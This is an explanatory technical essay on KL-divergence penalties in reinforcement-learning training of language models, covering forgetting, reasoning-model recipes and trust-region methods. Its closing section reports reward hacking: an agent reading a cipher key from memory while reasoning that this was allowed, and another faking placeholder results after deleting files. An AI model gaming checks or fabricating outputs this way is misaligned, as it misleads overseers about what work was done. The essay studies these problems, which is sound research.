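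The Bayesian view also separates choosing a target distribution from training a model to match it. Korbak and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that must never swear. Its target is the reference with every reply that contains swearing removed and the remaining probabilities rescaled. If 2% of the reference's replies contain swearing, the target is ln(1/0.98), or about 0.02 nats, from the reference. The developer has no β to choose in this case but must still choose one when rewards are graded, and Korbak and colleagues admit that their view offers little guidance on that choice.

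*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) adds that developers often don't want to maximise the reward without limit. Someone who rewards politeness probably wants polite answers, not the politest text possible. But this argument is close to distrusting the reward, since a correct reward would stop rising once extra politeness no longer improved the answer.

Korbak and colleagues also argue that the KL term, rather than reward maximisation, explains why training from human feedback works. Their evidence is that language models degenerate when trained to maximise reward alone, while some methods that minimise a divergence without reinforcement learning work well. The first point has held up poorly, because several teams since 2025 have trained strong reasoning models with no KL penalty.

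### Keeping earlier abilities

A perfect reward for one task does not measure how well the model still does everything else. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) measured how much models forget when they learn a new task. The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions or tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can, then tested the models on unrelated tasks. Supervised fine-tuning improved the new skill but weakened old ones. Reinforcement learning without a KL penalty reached similar performance on the new task, and old abilities barely declined.

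The team found that KL(original ‖ trained), measured on prompts from the new task, best predicted forgetting under either kind of training. A quadratic curve in this divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image network that learned to tell even digits from odd ones while the team tracked how well it still recognised clothing. For the language models, the figure was 71%.

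An experiment with the image network suggests that forgetting depends on the distance from the original network, not only on the training method. Many sets of labels give perfect accuracy on the digit task, because any even digit counts as a correct answer for an even one. The researchers calculated which set required the smallest divergence from the original network. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

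Reinforcement learning tends to stay close to the starting model because it learns from the model's own outputs. For rewards of 0 or 1, Shenfeld and colleagues prove that an idealised version converges to the policy closest to the starting model among those that always earn the reward. If the network can represent any distribution, this policy is the original one with the unrewarded answers removed, like the chatbot that never swears. For a problem that the original model solves 10% of the time, the KL divergence between this policy and the original is ln 10, or about 2.3 nats. As β approaches zero, the KL-penalised solution approaches this same policy, so in this idealised case no penalty is needed to select the nearest solution.

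These results support monitoring the KL divergence more strongly than they support penalising it, since the runs that forgot little had no penalty. InstructGPT's developers had also found that increasing β did not fully restore lost abilities. Shenfeld and colleagues caution that nobody knows whether the relationship holds for the largest models.

The direction of the divergence may matter too. GRPO's usual KL term follows the gradient of KL(reference ‖ policy), so it penalizes rare hacks only weakly. That direction also best predicted forgetting, so the term may be better at preserving old abilities than at preventing hacks. The evidence is limited, because the opposite direction predicted forgetting almost as well in the image experiment, with an R² of 0.93.

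### Why reasoning models dropped the penalty

In practice, training on verifiable rewards comes closest to the thought experiment of a correct reward. An answer checker has no training data for the policy to stray from, and it is almost always right on suitable problems. Many developers who train with such rewards have dropped the penalty, but they mostly cite speed and performance as their reasons.

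In *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen 2.5 base models with PPO on mathematics and reasoning problems. A response earned 1 if its final answer matched the correct one and 0 otherwise. On the 7-billion-parameter model, they tried a KL term in the reward and one in the loss. Training was most stable and final scores were highest with neither term. They also report that the KL terms slowed training, used computation and required extra tuning.

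The training setup was unusually unconstrained. It had no penalty, and PPO's clipping had no effect because each batch of responses was used for only one policy update. The 32-billion-parameter model still scored 84.9 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 83.3 for the model it started from. At least on this test, training without a penalty did not cause forgetting.

DAPO gives a different reason for dropping the penalty. It describes the penalty as a way to align a model without moving it far from its initial behaviour, then says models learning to reason at length can move far from it, so the restriction "is not necessary". This amounts to rejecting premise 5, that useful improvement is available close to the reference. The penalty holds back a model that needs to move far, but that need doesn't by itself make the move safe. DAPO addresses hacking separately in its next subsection,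 which says reward models are prone to it and chooses an answer checker instead. Its main results show the score on a mathematics competition rising from 30% to 50% as the other techniques are added one at a time, but don't separately report the effect of removing the penalty.

In a direct comparison, removing the KL penalty made little difference. *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with GRPO and found an average accuracy of 53.4% on five mathematics tests with the penalty and 54.0% without it. Some later teams simply followed earlier work in dropping the penalty. *UloRL* (2025), a recipe for very long outputs, lists its removal among the techniques taken from DAPO.

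*GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a large open-weight model, says that the team removed the KL term from its reasoning training "to accelerate RL improvement". Judge models supplied some of the rewards at this stage, so not all of them were simple programs. The team addressed hacking in a later stage that trained general behaviour, where it combined rules, reward models and language-model judges because ordinary reward models are easier to exploit.

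GLM-5's training also brought back a KL term for another purpose. Training for one goal after another had eroded skills learned earlier, so the team added a final stage in which models saved at the end of earlier stages acted as teachers. The policy generates responses, and the training signal for each token is

$$\ln \frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

The average of this expression over the policy's own tokens is the negative of KL(policy ‖ teacher), so raising it pulls the policy towards the teacher. The expression has the same form as the old penalty, but it acts after the main training instead of during it, to recover abilities.

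According to Lambert, Moonshot AI's recipes also omit the penalty and have no reference policy at all, up to and including the recipe for the 2.8-trillion-parameter model in *Kimi K3* (2026). He does not explain the company's choice in his lecture.

### Recipes that keep a KL term

The trend isn't universal. *ZeroGUI* (2025) trained agents to operate graphical interfaces and found that test performance fell when β was 0, 0.01 or 1, so the best setting lay between 0.01 and 1. The paper suggests that when the penalty is too weak, the policy drifts and overfits to its training tasks. This is plausible, since the agents trained on generated tasks and were tested on different ones. If so, the penalty helped the agents generalise, which would be useful even with a perfect reward.

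Some KL penalties measure distance from a model other than the starting policy. In experiments that trained small models from scratch, *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) found that GRPO collapsed without a KL penalty when the reward came only at the end of a task. That penalty measured distance from the policy that had generated the current data, because these experiments had no reference model. *GTR-Turbo* (2025) merges all the checkpoints saved so far in the run and penalises distance from the merged model. This model serves as a teacher and changes as training continues, so the penalty does not hold the policy near its starting point.

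Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) faced a more direct trade-off in *Tmax*. They trained models to complete tasks in a computer terminal, and runs often collapsed after about 300 steps. A small KL penalty made the collapse less severe but also lowered the overall reward. The paper gives no figures for either effect. The final recipe removes the penalty by setting β to zero and relies on other ways to keep training stable.

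The lower reward is weak evidence that the penalty made the agents worse. It is a training reward, which a penalty tends to reduce even when it improves the true reward. The tests that computed it also had serious flaws, which the team fixed in a later version of the work.

### Staying near the sampling policy

The other stabilisers in the TMax recipe limit how far the policy moves from the sampling policy, the model that generated the training data. In theory this is the previous policy, but large training systems generate text with one program and update the model with another, and rounding differences make the two programs assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. Many systems also keep generating text while training continues, so some responses come from a model that is several updates old.

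Small discrepancies matter more in long tasks. Ivison and colleagues saw instability increase after 10 turns of interaction, but saw none in pilot runs with fewer than five. They computed the network's last layer at higher numerical precision to reduce the discrepancies, and sampled 32 attempts per task instead of 8.

GLM-5's training handles the mismatch by dropping tokens. If the training program gives a token more than twice or less than half the probability that the generating program gave it, the token has no effect on the update. For example, a token with a probability of 0.010 when generated and 0.025 in training has a ratio of 2.5, so it is dropped.

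TMax uses divergence proximal policy optimization (DPPO), which *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduced. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (2026) explains why PPO's clipping by probability ratio suits language models badly: a rare token can reach a large ratio although hardly any probability has moved, while a common token can lose a lot of probability at a modest ratio. DPPO instead estimates the divergence $D_t$ between the sampling policy and the current policy at each position. It multiplies each token's contribution to the update by

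$$M_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } A_t\,(w_t - 1) > 0 \text{ and } D_t > \delta \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $A_t$ is the advantage, $w_t$ is the probability ratio and δ is the limit. A token drops out only if the policy has already moved too far and the update would push it further. Updates that bring the policy back still count, as they do in PPO.

TMax uses the simplest estimate of the divergence, the absolute change in the sampled token's probability, with a limit of 0.1. The table compares this with PPO at ε = 0.2.

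| Advantage | Probability when sampled | Current probability | Ratio | PPO | Change | DPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.001 | 0.003 | 3.00 | stops | 0.002 | continues |
| Positive | 0.50 | 0.65 | 1.30 | stops | 0.15 | stops |
| Negative | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.83 | continues | 0.15 | stops |

DPPO uses the ratio for a single token to test whether an update moves the policy further away. *Predictive Divergence Masks for LLM RL* (2026) replaces that test. *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) treats PPO, DAPO and DPPO as special cases of one method and proves an improvement guarantee for a family of divergences.

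All of this revives the original reason for trust regions, which is that data from one policy are a poor guide to updating a very different one. That reason has little to do with reward hacking. The sampling policy keeps changing, so small steps can still add up to a hack. DPPO may even let a rare hack become common faster than PPO does. If DPPO lets a token's probability change by 0.1 per update, a token that starts at 0.1% could pass 50% in five updates, compared with 35 at PPO's clipping limit. Real updates are usually much smaller than these limits, so the figures show only what each method permits.

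### Tests that accept the wrong answer

Hu and colleagues say that a minimal reward leaves "no room for potential reward hacking". This is nearly true of their own training, because they removed multiple-choice questions, proofs and other problems that their checker could not grade reliably. But other rewards computed by programs can still be hacked, because a program can apply its rule perfectly and still accept work that nobody wanted, as the points counter did in the boat race.

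The TMax data show how common this can be. Each task came with a program that tested the result. After the first version of the project, Ivison and colleagues had a language model, GPT 5.6 Sol, review all 14,601 tasks. It flagged 76.4% as having tests too weak to ensure that the agent had done the task, and another 10.9% as giving away the answer or the tests. It found no problem in only 7.7%. These are one model's judgements, and a weak test only makes cheating possible. Still, these rewards were evidently less reliable than the word "verifiable" suggests. The team used the same model to repair most of the tasks and discarded those it couldn't fix.

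The 9-billion-parameter agent still cheated occasionally after training on the repaired tasks with no KL penalty. A light check of its runs on a separate benchmark found two clear cases. In one, the agent was supposed to break a cipher by analysing it, but read the secret key from the program's memory. In its written reasoning, it called this cheating, then argued that the instructions did not forbid it. In the other, it accidentally deleted the documents it was meant to process, created placeholder files with the same names and filled in the results by hand. Both attempts scored zero. The team did not report a similar check of the model before training, so reinforcement learning may not be the cause.

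A KL penalty has a specific weakness against hacks of this kind. If a test awards 1 point to both a real solution and a cheat, the optimal policy multiplies their reference probabilities by the same factor, $e^{1/\beta}$, so the ratio between them stays the same however strong the penalty is. The table shows an easy problem, which the reference solves in 10% of attempts, and a hard one, which it solves in 0.01%. The reference cheats in 0.1% of attempts at each.

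| Problem | Outcome | Reference | β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Solved | 10% | 93.4% | 99.0% |
| Easy | Cheated | 0.1% | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| Hard | Solved | 0.01% | 1.3% | 8.7% |
| Hard | Cheated | 0.1% | 12.8% | 87.3% |

On the easy problem, cheating is rare even with a weak penalty. On the hard one, the policy cheats ten times as often as it solves the problem, whether the penalty is weak or strong, and strengthening the penalty reduces both cheating and solving. This fits the finding in the *Reward Hacking Benchmark* that models take more shortcuts on harder tasks. It could also explain why, in the coding experiments in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, a penalty strong enough to suppress hacking also prevented most of the useful learning.

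The penalty may do better in real training, which often stops short of the optimum. If a cheat succeeds early, training can reinforce it much faster than honest solutions, and a penalty might slow this. The evidence from training with language models as graders is mixed. A penalty helped in the mathematics experiments by Ackermann and colleagues, but Liu, Yu and colleagues found similar hacking at every penalty strength they tried.

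The comparisons that led developers to drop the penalty don't help settle this, because they measured reward, accuracy, response length or stability, not how often the policy cheated. Where these developers discuss hacking, they respond by improving the reward: they simplify it, combine several kinds of reward, or repair the tests. During reasoning and agent training, the main constraint they still use is a limit on how far the policy drifts from the sampling policy, which is meant to keep training stable.
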